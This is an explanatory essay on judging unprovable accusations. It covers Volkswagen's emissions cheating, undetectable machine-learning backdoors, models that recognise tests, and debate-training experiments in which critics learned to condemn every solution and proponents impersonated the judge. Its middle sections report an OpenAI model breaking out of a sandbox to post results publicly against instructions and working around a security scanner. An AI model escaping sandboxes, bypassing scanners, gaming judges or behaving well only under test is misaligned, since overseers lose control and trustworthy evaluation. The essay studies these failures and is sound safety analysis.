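The report did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two cars with the highest emissions as Volkswagens.

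The researchers could exclude some innocent explanations, but not all of them. None of the cars showed a fault code, and their engines were already warm, which normally keeps emissions down. Car A emitted more while it was cleaning its soot filter, but less than twice as much, which could not explain a factor of 15. However, Car B met the limit on flat motorways with the cruise control on, so its emissions system might have worked poorly on hills and in traffic. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars they tested.

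They had therefore demonstrated that two cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but not that anyone had intended this. Automotive Fleet reports that Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014. The California Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked the company for an explanation and, unlike the SEC in the Madoff case, ran their own tests. The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016) describes a later indictment, which alleges that Volkswagen gave the regulators false data and blamed innocent mechanical and technical problems. The indictment also alleges that Volkswagen knowingly left the cheating software in place during a voluntary recall in 2015 that was supposedly meant to fix those problems.

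The explanations held for about eighteen months. On 18 September 2015, the EPA issued a notice accusing Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act, and in November it issued a second about larger diesel engines in models from 2014 to 2016. Later that month, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen officials admitted that all its American cars with those engines had carried such software since 2009. The company eventually pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements, according to the Department of Justice.

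By the time of the university's study, the cars had been exceeding the emissions limit in ordinary traffic for about five years. Drivers could not see the excess emissions, and regulators were testing in the laboratory. A failure in use becomes evidence only if someone can notice it. A week after its first notice, the EPA announced that it would start screening for this kind of software.

### Triggers that an inspector cannot find

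Volkswagen's software responded to a published driving pattern, so anyone who drove differently could expose it. Someone who wants to hide a flaw can choose a secret trigger instead. In machine learning, a flaw with a secret trigger is called a backdoor. The model behaves normally until it receives an input with a hidden feature, then gives the answer that whoever planted the backdoor wants.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that backdoors can be impossible to detect in practice. Its first result covers inspectors who can submit inputs and see the answers but cannot look inside the model. A malicious developer can use a digital signature to add a backdoor to any model. The backdoor responds only to inputs with a valid signature, so an inspector without the developer's secret key would have to forge a signature to trigger it.

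If one input in 2¹²⁸ set off a backdoor, an inspector who tried a billion random inputs a second for a century would have about one chance in a hundred billion billion of finding it. An ordinary fault that rare would be almost no cause for concern. But the 3/*n* rule holds only if the inputs in use arise in the same way as those in the tests, and here they may not, because the holder of the key can cause the failure at any time.

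The second result covers inspectors who can see the model's structure, its internal numbers and its training data. The proof applies only to certain algorithms that choose a set of features at random and then learn how much weight to give each one. The developer uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the supposedly random choices. An inspector with limited computing power cannot tell the tampered model from an honest one.

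Both results rest on the standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient method can solve certain problems. Researchers widely believe these assumptions but have not proved them. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under these assumptions, it is impossible to detect backdoors in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. This holds in general for inspectors who can only submit inputs, but for inspectors with full access it holds only for the algorithms that the second result's proof covers. Large language models do not learn in the way that proof requires, so it does not show that a full inspection of one must fail.

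A critic who suspects such a backdoor is worse off than the researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars, because changing the test conditions will not reveal it. Seizing the model may not help either, although seizing the key would. A judge could do better by controlling how the developer trains the model. In the second construction, for example, the developer has to control the random choices, so a judge could block that attack by supplying them and verifying that the developer used them. Otherwise, the first clear evidence may come when someone uses the trigger, if the input was recorded and can be run again.

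### AI models that can recognise a test

A model can behave differently under test even if nobody has planted a trigger. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If training had led a model with this ability to follow the rules only when it detected a test, it could pass for the same reason Volkswagen's cars did.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of the tasks that it treats as real work and never in those that it treats as tests. It recognises 98% of tests and mistakes the other 2% for real work, so it breaks the rule in one test out of 5,000 on average. A set of 1,000 tests will show no violations about 82% of the time. When that happens, the 3/*n* rule will give an upper limit of 0.3% on the violation rate, which is less than a third of the rate in real use.

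A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use, just as a driver who spots a speed camera may already have been keeping to the limit. To establish that recognition matters, a judge has to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar tasks that it takes for real work. The road measurements provided this comparison for Volkswagen's cars. One practical approach is to build tests from records of real use, which makes them harder to distinguish from real tasks.

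### A model that kept trying

Tests can also miss a problem even when the model doesn't recognise them as tests, because real use is different. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a model that can work unsupervised for very long periods.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to share its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit publicly. It was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have blocked outside access, but after about an hour it found a weakness and posted its results. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem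 and worked around a security scanner that had blocked its first attempt.

Earlier models usually stopped when they met such a restriction. OpenAI says tests intended for shorter tasks may miss what happens when a model keeps trying for hours or days. Many of the usual safety controls also check one action at a time, so they can miss a series of steps that each look harmless but together lead to an unacceptable result. The earlier tests therefore did not establish that the model would respect a restriction throughout a long task. OpenAI does not report how many internal tasks went wrong, so its account does not show how common these failures were.

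The account is not evidence that the model was hiding its behaviour from tests. The contest was part of an internal evaluation, and in the other case the model wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get past the scanner. Volkswagen's software, by contrast, lowered emissions whenever it detected a test.

OpenAI paused access to the model and used the incidents to write new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work and can pause it. The company then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The replays could not test how the safeguards would handle kinds of failure that had not yet happened.

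OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards for several weeks. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knew nothing else should give even odds that the next several weeks would also pass without one. The replays justify more confidence, but it is hard to say how much more.

### Turning failures into evidence

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do, so developers should release models in stages, watch them closely and be ready to withdraw them. A staged release may give a critic whose warning nobody could check beforehand an actual failure to point to while few people depend on the system.

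Suppose a flaw appears once in 50,000 tasks and a developer expects to handle 10 million tasks a month. A full release would cause about 200 failures in the first month. If the developer starts with 1% of the tasks, it should expect two failures and has an 86% chance of seeing at least one. If it does, it can then fix the flaw or withdraw the system before the other 99% of the tasks are at risk.

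If the first 100,000 tasks are clean, the next stage may still bring failures. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, so after *n* clean tasks, the number of failures to allow for in the next *m* tasks is about

3 × *m*/*n*.

A developer who moves straight to 10 million tasks should allow for up to 300 failures, compared with three for one who adds only another 100,000. Small steps limit the damage at each stage but take longer, since the developer would have to double the total seven times to pass 10 million.

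Incident reports let users combine evidence that none of them has alone. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 uses of an infusion pump, a hospital that uses the pump 30,000 times has only a 26% chance of seeing it. Ten such hospitals together have a 95% chance. A hospital that does see the fault may dismiss it as a fluke unless it learns of similar faults elsewhere.

Staged release catches a flaw only if it appears during the early stages. The roofer's sealant would pass a trial on ten houses over one summer. Someone who had planted a backdoor could wait to trigger it until the whole country was using the model. If nobody is measuring the right thing, as with Volkswagen's exhaust, even years of full release may produce no evidence.

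A developer also cannot always undo a small failure. OpenAI quickly closed its model's public submission to the contest, but other participants had already seen the method and later used it in record-breaking entries. This seems to have done little harm. Publishing someone's medical records or instructions for making a weapon would have been much more serious.

### When the first failure is the costly one

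Trying a system on a small scale first is not enough when even one failure would do unacceptable harm, as when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing all seven people on board. Suppose each laboratory's containment system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of releasing a deadly virus that can spread around the world. Opening one laboratory instead of 100 cuts the chance of a release in the first year from about 10% to 0.1%, but a virus released from one laboratory can spread just as far as a virus released from 100. Ten years without a release at the first laboratory would also be weak evidence that the other 99 were safe, since a system with this flaw has a 99% chance of going ten years without a release.

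Near misses can help reveal these flaws if the system usually gives some warning before it fails. If a containment system has two barriers and the first one fails, the staff can investigate while the second still holds. They can't do this if both barriers fail at once.

Littlewood and Strigini propose designing the system around the software so that safety does not depend on the software being extremely reliable. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that forbid assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in every 10,000 times it has to act. About 30,000 realistic trials without a failure can support a claim at that level. A plant that needs more protection must get it from a separate safety mechanism.

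If two mechanisms each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one demand in 100 million. But tests on a practical scale cannot confirm that the failures are independent, a difficulty Butler and Finelli also found with separately written programs. Designers can make a shared fault less likely by choosing mechanisms with little in common, such as a computer that orders a reactor to shut down and control rods that drop under their own weight when the power fails.

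## What happens when a judge believes accusations without proof?

A judge must accept or reject the work even when nobody can check a critic's warning. If the judge believes every unproven accusation, any critic can block any work, including sound work (a false alarm). If the judge believes none of them, flawed work will be accepted (a missed flaw) whenever critics cannot demonstrate what is wrong with it.

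### When an accusation alone should be enough

Let *c* be the cost of rejecting sound work, *m* the cost of accepting flawed work, and *p* the probability that the work is flawed, given everything the judge has heard. Rejecting the work costs (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and accepting it costs *pm*. Rejecting is cheaper when *pm* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *m*).

If missing a flaw is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, the judge should reject any work with more than a 1/11 (about 9%) chance of being flawed, which includes work that has a 90% chance of being sound.

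Suppose that 5% of all work is flawed. An honest critic who cannot prove anything raises the alarm on 80% of the flawed work and 10% of the sound work. Out of 1,000 pieces of work, 50 are flawed and the critic flags 40 of them. The critic also flags 95 of the 950 sound ones. After an alarm, the probability of a flaw is

40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

This is well above 9%, so the judge should reject everything the critic flags, even though about 70% of it is sound. The 95 false alarms and ten missed flaws add up to a loss of 195*c*, compared with 500*c* for accepting all the work.

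Whether the critic is useful depends on how bad a missed flaw is compared with a false alarm. If a missed flaw is less than about 2.4 times as bad, the judge should accept the work even if the critic raises an alarm. If it is more than 19 times as bad, a judge without a critic should reject everything. The critic's silence then helps by lowering the probability of a flaw to 1.2%, which justifies accepting the work until a missed flaw is about 86 times as bad as a false alarm.

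A developer can often make a critic more cautious or more aggressive. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model trained to point out bugs in code, is an early example. It caught more planted bugs than paid human reviewers did but also invented some, and its developers could adjust the balance between the two errors. The best setting depends on *m*, as these invented figures for 1,000 pieces of work show:

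| Critic | Flawed work flagged | Sound work flagged | Total cost if *m* = 10*c* | Total cost if *m* = 50*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% | 4% | 188*c* | 788*c* |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 195*c* | 595*c* |
| Aggressive | 95% | 30% | 310*c* | 410*c* |

### A critic who gains from every rejection

These calculations assume that the critic flags work only when it suspects a flaw. In AI debate, the critic usually gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the proponent's work, whether or not the work is flawed. If the judge rejects whatever the critic flags, the critic does best by flagging everything.

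The probability of a flaw after an alarm is then still 5%. This is below the 9% threshold, so the judge should ignore the alarm, and all 50 flawed pieces get through. A judge who kept believing the critic would reject all 1,000 pieces, for a loss of 950*c*, almost twice the loss with no critic.

Economists call an alarm like this cheap talk, meaning a statement that the speaker can make without effort or penalty and that the listener cannot verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with the models of hard evidence described earlier, in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie.

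Cheap talk can still be informative if the two sides want similar things. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a better-informed speaker whose aims differ somewhat from the listener's. They found that the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies. In the equilibrium that is best for both sides, the speaker reveals more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

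For example, suppose storm damage to a house is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100,000. A surveyor sees the damage, and an insurer pays its best estimate after hearing the surveyor's report. The surveyor wants the insurer to pay £10,000 more than the true amount. If the insurer believed exact figures, the surveyor would add £10,000 to each one. But the surveyor can credibly say whether the damage is above or below £30,000. The insurer then pays the middle of the reported range, £65,000 or £15,000. When the damage is exactly £30,000, the surveyor would like a payment of £40,000, which is equally far from both payments. For any other amount of damage, the surveyor prefers the payment that follows from a true report. If the surveyor wanted at least £25,000 extra, no report would be credible.

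A more extreme case is a critic who wants a rejection whatever the truth is. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) finds that speakers whose preferences do not depend on the truth can gain credibility by making their self-serving information less precise.

One way to do this is to have the critic compare several pieces of work. Suppose the critic in the earlier example looks at three pieces at a time and names the most suspicious, breaking ties at random. The piece it names has about an 11% chance of being flawed, so the judge should reject it. The other two have about a 2% chance each, so the judge should accept them. The critic gets exactly one rejection whichever piece it names, so it gains nothing by lying. The total cost falls from 500*c* to about 420*c* per 1,000 pieces, much less than it would fall with an honest critic.

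But this critic has no reason to tell the truth either. *Robust Communication* (2025) points out that such a speaker must be indifferent between all the messages it might send. If the critic has even a slight private grudge against one of the three authors, it will name that author every time. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, adds small private biases like this to the theory. Persuasion is then generally impossible when the speaker's preferences are statistically independent of the listener's, but a small dislike of lying can make some informative arrangements stable again.

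These models assume that the judge cannot check anything the critic says. A real critique usually mixes claims the judge can check with claims it cannot, and the judge also sees the work itself. So the theory alone cannot predict what happens when developers train a critic to win.

### Critics that learned to condemn everything

In July 2026, a small research team reported training AI models to debate solutions to competition-style maths problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard test set. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, played both proponent and critic. The judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, which the team did not train further.

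The team compared four ways of training the proponent:

- rewarding it for matching the true answer;
- rewarding it for convincing the judge, with no critic;
- adding one critique before the verdict;
- adding a critique, a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic.

Each training step of a debate run used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250.

The proponent's accuracy on new problems rose in all four runs. Both kinds of debate did better than training without a critic but worse than training on the true answers. When the judge was the debaters' own model, the four methods did about equally well. That judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start.

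In the longer debates with the weaker judge, however, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to use harsh, emotive language to call every solution inadequate, without identifying a real error. It also learned to say at first that the solution seemed correct, then condemn it in the final turn, when the proponent could no longer reply. The stronger judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but more gradually.

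The proponent kept improving even as the judge got worse, probably because training compared each attempt with other attempts at the same question. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and half the attempts are right. The average reward is 0.2, so right solutions get 0.1 more than average and wrong ones 0.1 less. The proponent can learn from this difference even though the judge rejects most of its correct solutions. If the judge rejected everything, all attempts would get the same reward and the proponent would have nothing to learn from.

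This evidence is preliminary because the team ran each setup only once and spent more effort refining the instructions for debate than for training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the model could already solve most of these problems. They think this is why the team weakened the model by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

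### Limiting what the critic can say

The August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of them on its own.

The judge voted eight times on each debate. The proponent's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic got the rest. If six votes went to the proponent, it earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore gained from every vote to reject, even when the solution was correct.

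Debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers. Using the peak accuracies given earlier,

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%.

The gain is only about two percentage points. It comes from four debate runs, three runs without a critic and one run with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent.

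They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak when there was a critic. Without one, the proponent learned to insert text impersonating the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. With a critic, the verdicts stayed about as reliable as they had been for much longer. On a task with no known answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and would not know when to stop training.

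The critic did not become honest, though. The researchers instructed it to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely by the end. Critics instructed to make the strongest case against every solution ended up behaving the same way. Some of their objections identified steps the proponent had skipped, while others quibbled about the problem's wording. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic also invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proponent had misread the question.

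The word limit on critiques kept this under control. The researchers enforced it by reducing the critic's reward for longer critiques, but let the critic reason privately at any length. In preliminary experiments without a limit, accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues now think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

Kenton and colleagues interpret these results favourably. After training, the developer keeps only the proponent's first answer. The critic's role is to make the training signal more accurate, much as a defence lawyer has to argue for a client whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a critic may lie as long as the proponent learns to give better answers. The July results also fit this view, since accuracy rose even as the verdicts got worse.

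A less favourable reading is that both critics learned to win without finding errors, and that the researchers needed the true answers to see that training had helped. A proponent facing a critic who attacks everything learns to give answers that survive attack. A correct answer in competition maths usually has a clear argument behind it, but in open-ended research the best answer may be harder to defend than a mediocre one, so the proponent might learn to avoid it.

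Both readings can be right because they concern different uses of a critic. For training, the judge only needs to reward good answers more than bad ones on average. But someone deciding whether to release a particular piece of code needs to know whether the accusation against that code is true, and a critic that condemns nearly everything is of little help.

### Unfounded security reports at curl

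People have similar problems with critics who are rewarded for finding flaws. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, installed on billions of devices. In 2019, the project started a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting genuine security vulnerabilities. By July 2025, it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a blog post by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg.

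By then, about 20% of the reports that year were "AI slop", the project's name for worthless reports produced with AI. Many others were wrong for other reasons, and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four members of a seven-person security team worked on each report, usually for 30 minutes to three hours each, so a report took 1.5 to 12 person-hours. At one genuine vulnerability per 20 reports, the team spent 30 to 240 person-hours to find each one.

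curl's maintainers could usually check an accusation, unlike the judge in the earlier calculations. But a report took far less effort to produce with AI than it did to check. Reporters also exaggerated, and LWN, a news site about free software, quotes Stenberg as complaining that every report was labelled critical. A label on every report could not tell the maintainers which ones to read first.

The project tried several remedies before it ended the bounty. It required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning reporters did not work well because they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg also considered charging a refundable fee, a form of bond, but thought it would be hostile for an open project.

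curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Its new policy, as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said that a bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith. The project also moved its reporting to the software site GitHub, but went back to its previous platform, HackerOne, in March without bringing back the payments.

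The reports then improved. In April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, and almost all were written with the help of AI. Of these reports, 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, and more of the rest than before identified ordinary bugs. If each report still took as long to check, the team would need about 10 to 80 hours to find each vulnerability.

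Stenberg does not attribute the change to the end of the bounty. When someone asked on social media what the project had changed, he replied, under the name bagder, that it had changed nothing and that the tools had changed. In an informal poll, people from more than 25 other software projects told him they had seen the same trend, and curl's decision could not explain the trend in those projects. Removing the money may have discouraged some people from making things up, but AI tools improved too, so it is hard to tell how much.

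The newer reports also often include code that triggers the problem. Maintainers can run this code, so the critic is now demonstrating the problem rather than only claiming it exists.

This has not made the workload manageable. By mid-2026, the project was receiving more than one report a day, and it accepted none in July so that its maintainers could rest. Since 26 October, it has asked people to submit less serious vulnerabilities publicly, partly so that others can help assess them.

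Exaggeration also remains a problem. The curl project had asked to join a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic, and in November 2026 the service sent it 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed only five (11%) as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, which were still worth fixing. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a suggested fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

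## What can make an unproven accusation credible?

The maintainers of curl can run the code that comes with a good report. A judge who can't test an accusation this way must consider how much more often the critic would accuse flawed work than sound work. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. The honest critic in the previous section accused 80% of flawed work and 10% of sound work, a ratio of 8. Multiplying the odds of a flaw before an accusation by this ratio gives the odds after it. If 5% of work is flawed, the odds are 1 to 19 before and 8 to 19 after, which is the chance of about 30% calculated earlier.

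A judge can raise the ratio by changing what critics stand to lose, by testing them, or by comparing several of them.

### Making the critic pay for being wrong

Suppose a critic gains *r* if an accusation proves right and loses *b* if it proves wrong. A critic who thinks that the probability of a flaw is *p* expects to profit only when *pr* > (1 − *p*)*b*, which rearranges to

*p* > *b* ÷ (*b* + *r*).

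With a £1,000 reward and a £4,000 stake, a critic should accuse only if they are more than 80% confident. The judge can set the stake so that the critic's threshold for accusing matches the judge's threshold for rejecting work. If a missed flaw is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the judge should reject work when the probability of a flaw is above 1/11. A £100 stake against a £1,000 reward makes the critic accuse at that same threshold.

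Short sellers take on a stake of this kind. They borrow shares, sell them, and hope to buy them back for less. Suppose a share sells for £100, would fall to £20 if the company's fraud came out, and would rise to £120 if the company proved sound. Borrowing it costs £10 a year:

| Years until the truth comes out | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £70 | £30 | 30% |
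| 3 | £50 | £50 | 50% |
| 5 | £30 | £70 | 70% |
| 8 | £0 | £100 | 100% |

Wirecard collapsed five years after the Financial Times published its first articles on the company's accounts. Many critics with good reasons for suspicion would not bet against a company's shares if they might have to wait that long.

A short position also shows a critic's conviction only while the critic holds it. If the accusation itself pushes the price down to £85, a critic who buys the shares back the next day makes about £15 whether or not there was a fraud. Ruling this out would require locking up the critic's money until the facts were known.

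A critic can back an accusation by staking money on it, but many flaws never come to light. If only one real flaw in three does, and the critic forfeits the stake otherwise, a critic who is certain of a flaw and stakes £1,000 to win £1,000 expects to lose about £333. The judge could return the stake whenever no flaw emerges, but then a false accuser would usually get it back too.

### When the evidence appears after the alarm

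Blockchain engineers found a case where stakes fail to make an accusation credible, even though everyone can eventually see the evidence. A blockchain is a record of transactions, grouped into blocks, that many computers maintain together. Some, called full nodes, download and check everything. Others, called light clients, save effort by downloading only a short header for each block.

If a full node finds an invalid transaction, it can send light clients a fraud proof, which contains that transaction and the relevant parts of the record before and after it. This counts as a demonstration here because a light client can check it without reading the rest of the block. But the producers of a block could publish the header and withhold the data. The full nodes would then know that something is wrong but lack the data they need to prove it, as Feist (2019) explains in *Primer on data availability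 checks*.

A full node could raise an alarm that data is missing. The producer can then publish the data, and anyone who checks afterwards will find it there. They cannot tell whether the producer withheld the data until the alarm, the node raised a false alarm, or the network temporarily lost the data with nobody at fault.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described the resulting problem as the fisherman's dilemma, a fisherman being a node that watches for faults. The rules have to treat both histories alike, because they look the same afterwards:

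- If an alarm followed by the data earns a reward, critics can make money by raising alarms about data that was there all along.
- If it earns nothing and costs nothing, an attacker can flood the network with false alarms, and everyone wastes effort checking them.
- If it costs the critic money, a dishonest producer can withhold data, wait for an honest alarm, and then publish. Honest critics lose money each time and eventually give up.

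The solution is to let light clients check for themselves by each requesting a few randomly chosen pieces of the block. Sampling alone would not be enough, because 100 missing bytes in a 10-megabyte block could hide a fraudulent transaction, and a random sample would almost certainly miss them. So the producer must first expand the data with an erasure code, which spreads the information so that any sufficiently large share of the pieces can restore the whole block.

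For example, suppose the data consists of the numbers 3 and 5. Only one straight line has height 3 at position 0 and height 5 at position 1. The producer also publishes the line's heights at positions 2 and 3, which are 7 and 9. Any two of the four numbers determine the line, so a producer who wants to hide any of the data must withhold at least three of them.

With larger blocks, the same method forces a cheat to withhold more than half of the pieces. A light client that asks for 20 random pieces then has less than about one chance in a million of receiving them all. If it receives them all, it can be confident that full nodes could get the data too, and that an honest one would have sent a fraud proof if anything was invalid. Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin built and tested a system that combines both checks (*Fraud and Data Availability Proofs*, 2018). It works without an honest majority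 of block producers, but it needs enough honest nodes to pass the data on.

The producer can still cheat by encoding the data wrongly. A critic can prove this, but with the simplest codes the proof needs about as many pieces as the original block contained. Feist says researchers are looking for smaller proofs or ways to avoid needing them.

*State of the art of Data Availability* describes a simpler approach, in which a committee of trusted parties downloads all the data and signs a statement that it is available. If the rules require seven signatures out of ten, seven dishonest members could vouch for data that nobody else can get.

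With random sampling, the judge doesn't have to believe the alarm, but must be able to recognise a genuine piece of data. Light clients can check each piece against the block's header. An auditor who had asked Wirecard for randomly chosen payment records would have had no similar way to detect forgeries.

### Testing critics on planted flaws

A critic who stakes something on an accusation shows confidence, but an overconfident critic may stake a lot and still be wrong. The judge can measure a critic's reliability directly by mixing items with known flaws among items known to be sound and checking which ones the critic flags.

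Suppose a buyer shows the antique dealer from the first section 20 modern copies and 20 genuine chairs in random order. The dealer calls 18 of the copies and one of the genuine chairs fake. The likelihood ratio is

(18 ÷ 20) ÷ (1 ÷ 20) = 18.

If 5% of the chairs on the market are copies, a chair the dealer rejects has about a 49% chance of being a copy (odds of 18 to 19). The buyer now has a reason to trust a judgement that the dealer cannot explain.

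Forty chairs are a small test, though. A dealer who wrongly rejects 15% of genuine chairs would still have about an 18% chance of rejecting at most one of the 20 genuine chairs. For that dealer, the ratio would be only 6, and a rejected chair would have a 24% chance of being a copy. Such a dealer would be very unlikely to do this well on a test with 200 chairs of each kind.

Planted items also let the judge penalise false alarms without waiting for the truth to come out. Suppose a critic earns one point for every rejection, and the judge secretly knows that 5% of the items are sound. If the critic cannot tell which these are and rejects items indiscriminately, it earns a point 95% of the time and is penalised the other 5%. It will lose points on average if the penalty is above 19 points.

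Both uses fail if the critic can recognise the planted items, because it could judge those honestly and condemn everything else. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed its diesel cars to meet emissions limits only during laboratory tests.

The test also covers only flaws like the planted ones. If all 20 copies came from modern factories, the dealer's score is little evidence of an ability to spot forgeries made from old timber. Similarly, a critic who is good at finding bugs that engineers inserted by hand may not be good at finding the bugs in AI-written code. The judge would most like to test the critic on flaws that nobody else can find, but those are the hardest to plant. To test a critic of obfuscated arguments, the judge would need false arguments whose errors are as well hidden as the real one, and nobody has a general method for making them.

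### Proving that two things differ

When a critic claims only that two things are different, the judge can test the claim without knowing in advance whether it is true, unlike in a test with planted flaws. The colour-blind friend in the earlier example tested such a claim about two balls.

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in the 1980s how to apply the idea to a hard mathematical question. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Someone can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the new names, but proving that they are not means ruling out every possible renaming. With only 20 points, there are about 2.4 quintillion.

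For a small case, take six points joined in a ring and six points joined as two separate triangles. Both have six lines, and every point has two neighbours, but no renaming turns one into the other. The test works as follows:

1. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The judge shuffles the names of its points and shows the result to the critic.
3. The critic says which graph it came from.

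If the graphs are not isomorphic, a critic with enough computing power can always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, and even a critic with unlimited computing power can only guess. So 20 correct answers in a row are as convincing as they were with the balls.

A critic who is often but not always right can pass a longer version of the test. Someone who is right 75% of the time will get about 75 of 100 answers right, and a guesser would do at least that well only about once in 3.5 million attempts.

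The coin toss must stay secret, and the judge has to remove every other clue. A taster who claims that a winemaker has secretly changed the recipe might pass the test only because one bottle is colder. Even a perfect score shows only that the wines differ, and the new recipe could be an improvement rather than a flaw.

The judge can produce unlimited copies by shuffling, each of which keeps the structure in dispute and hides everything else. Most arguments have no equivalent of shuffling. A judge who randomly reworded a flawed physics argument might remove the flaw or add another, and would not know which had happened.

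### When several critics agree

If critics make their mistakes independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Alarms from two critics, each with a ratio of 8, have a combined ratio of 64, which raises the probability of a flaw from 5% to 77%. A third such alarm raises it to 96%.

Agreement among critics is much weaker evidence if something can mislead them all. Suppose each of three critics still flags 80% of flawed work and 10% of sound work, but half of those false alarms come from a rumour that persuades all three to flag the same 5% of sound work. All three then flag about 51% of flawed work and just over 5% of sound work, a ratio of about 10. When all three flag a work, the probability that it is flawed is only 35%, compared with 30% when a single critic flags it. Adding more critics could never raise the ratio above 20, because the rumour would make all of them flag 5% of sound work.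 Several copies of one AI model are likely to have this problem, since they learned from the same data.

Critics may also decide whether to speak based on what they expect other critics to do. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person who could abuse several potential victims. Suppose a manager could harass two employees and would lose his career if both reported him. He has a strong reason to harass only one, so a real victim will expect the other employee to have nothing to report. Reporting alone is unlikely to lead to a conviction and may bring retaliation. Each employee's decision then depends more on whether the other seems likely to report than on what the manager did.

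In the model, this can make reports almost worthless as evidence, and abuse becomes common. One proposed remedy is a milder punishment, which gives the manager less reason to stop at one victim, so two reports are more likely to reflect two real offences. A later version, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020), finds that the problem arises when the punishment is severe and a court combines accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offence, without specifying which.

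Fear of retaliation can also silence a lone critic. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) consider an authority that relies on a monitor, such as an employee, to report on someone who can threaten to retaliate if the authority intervenes. If inspectors visit a workplace only after a complaint, the visit reveals that someone complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that a successful policy must blur this signal by sometimes intervening without a complaint and sometimes not intervening after one.

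Suppose an employer threatens to sack a worker after any inspection. If inspectors respond to every complaint and make no other visits, complaining raises the worker's chance of being sacked from zero to 100%. If they instead visit 6% of workplaces with a complaint and 2% of those without, complaining raises that chance from 2% to 6%. In 1,000 workplaces with 100 complaints, they would make 6 visits prompted by complaints and 18 others, so an inspected employer could be only 25% sure that the worker had complained.

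The authority can then increase enforcement gradually, for instance to 60% and 20%, which leaves the employer's 25% unchanged. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend first getting people to complain, then scaling up enforcement without making an intervention any more revealing. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, the peer-reviewed version, similarly finds that responding too strongly to reports shuts down communication.

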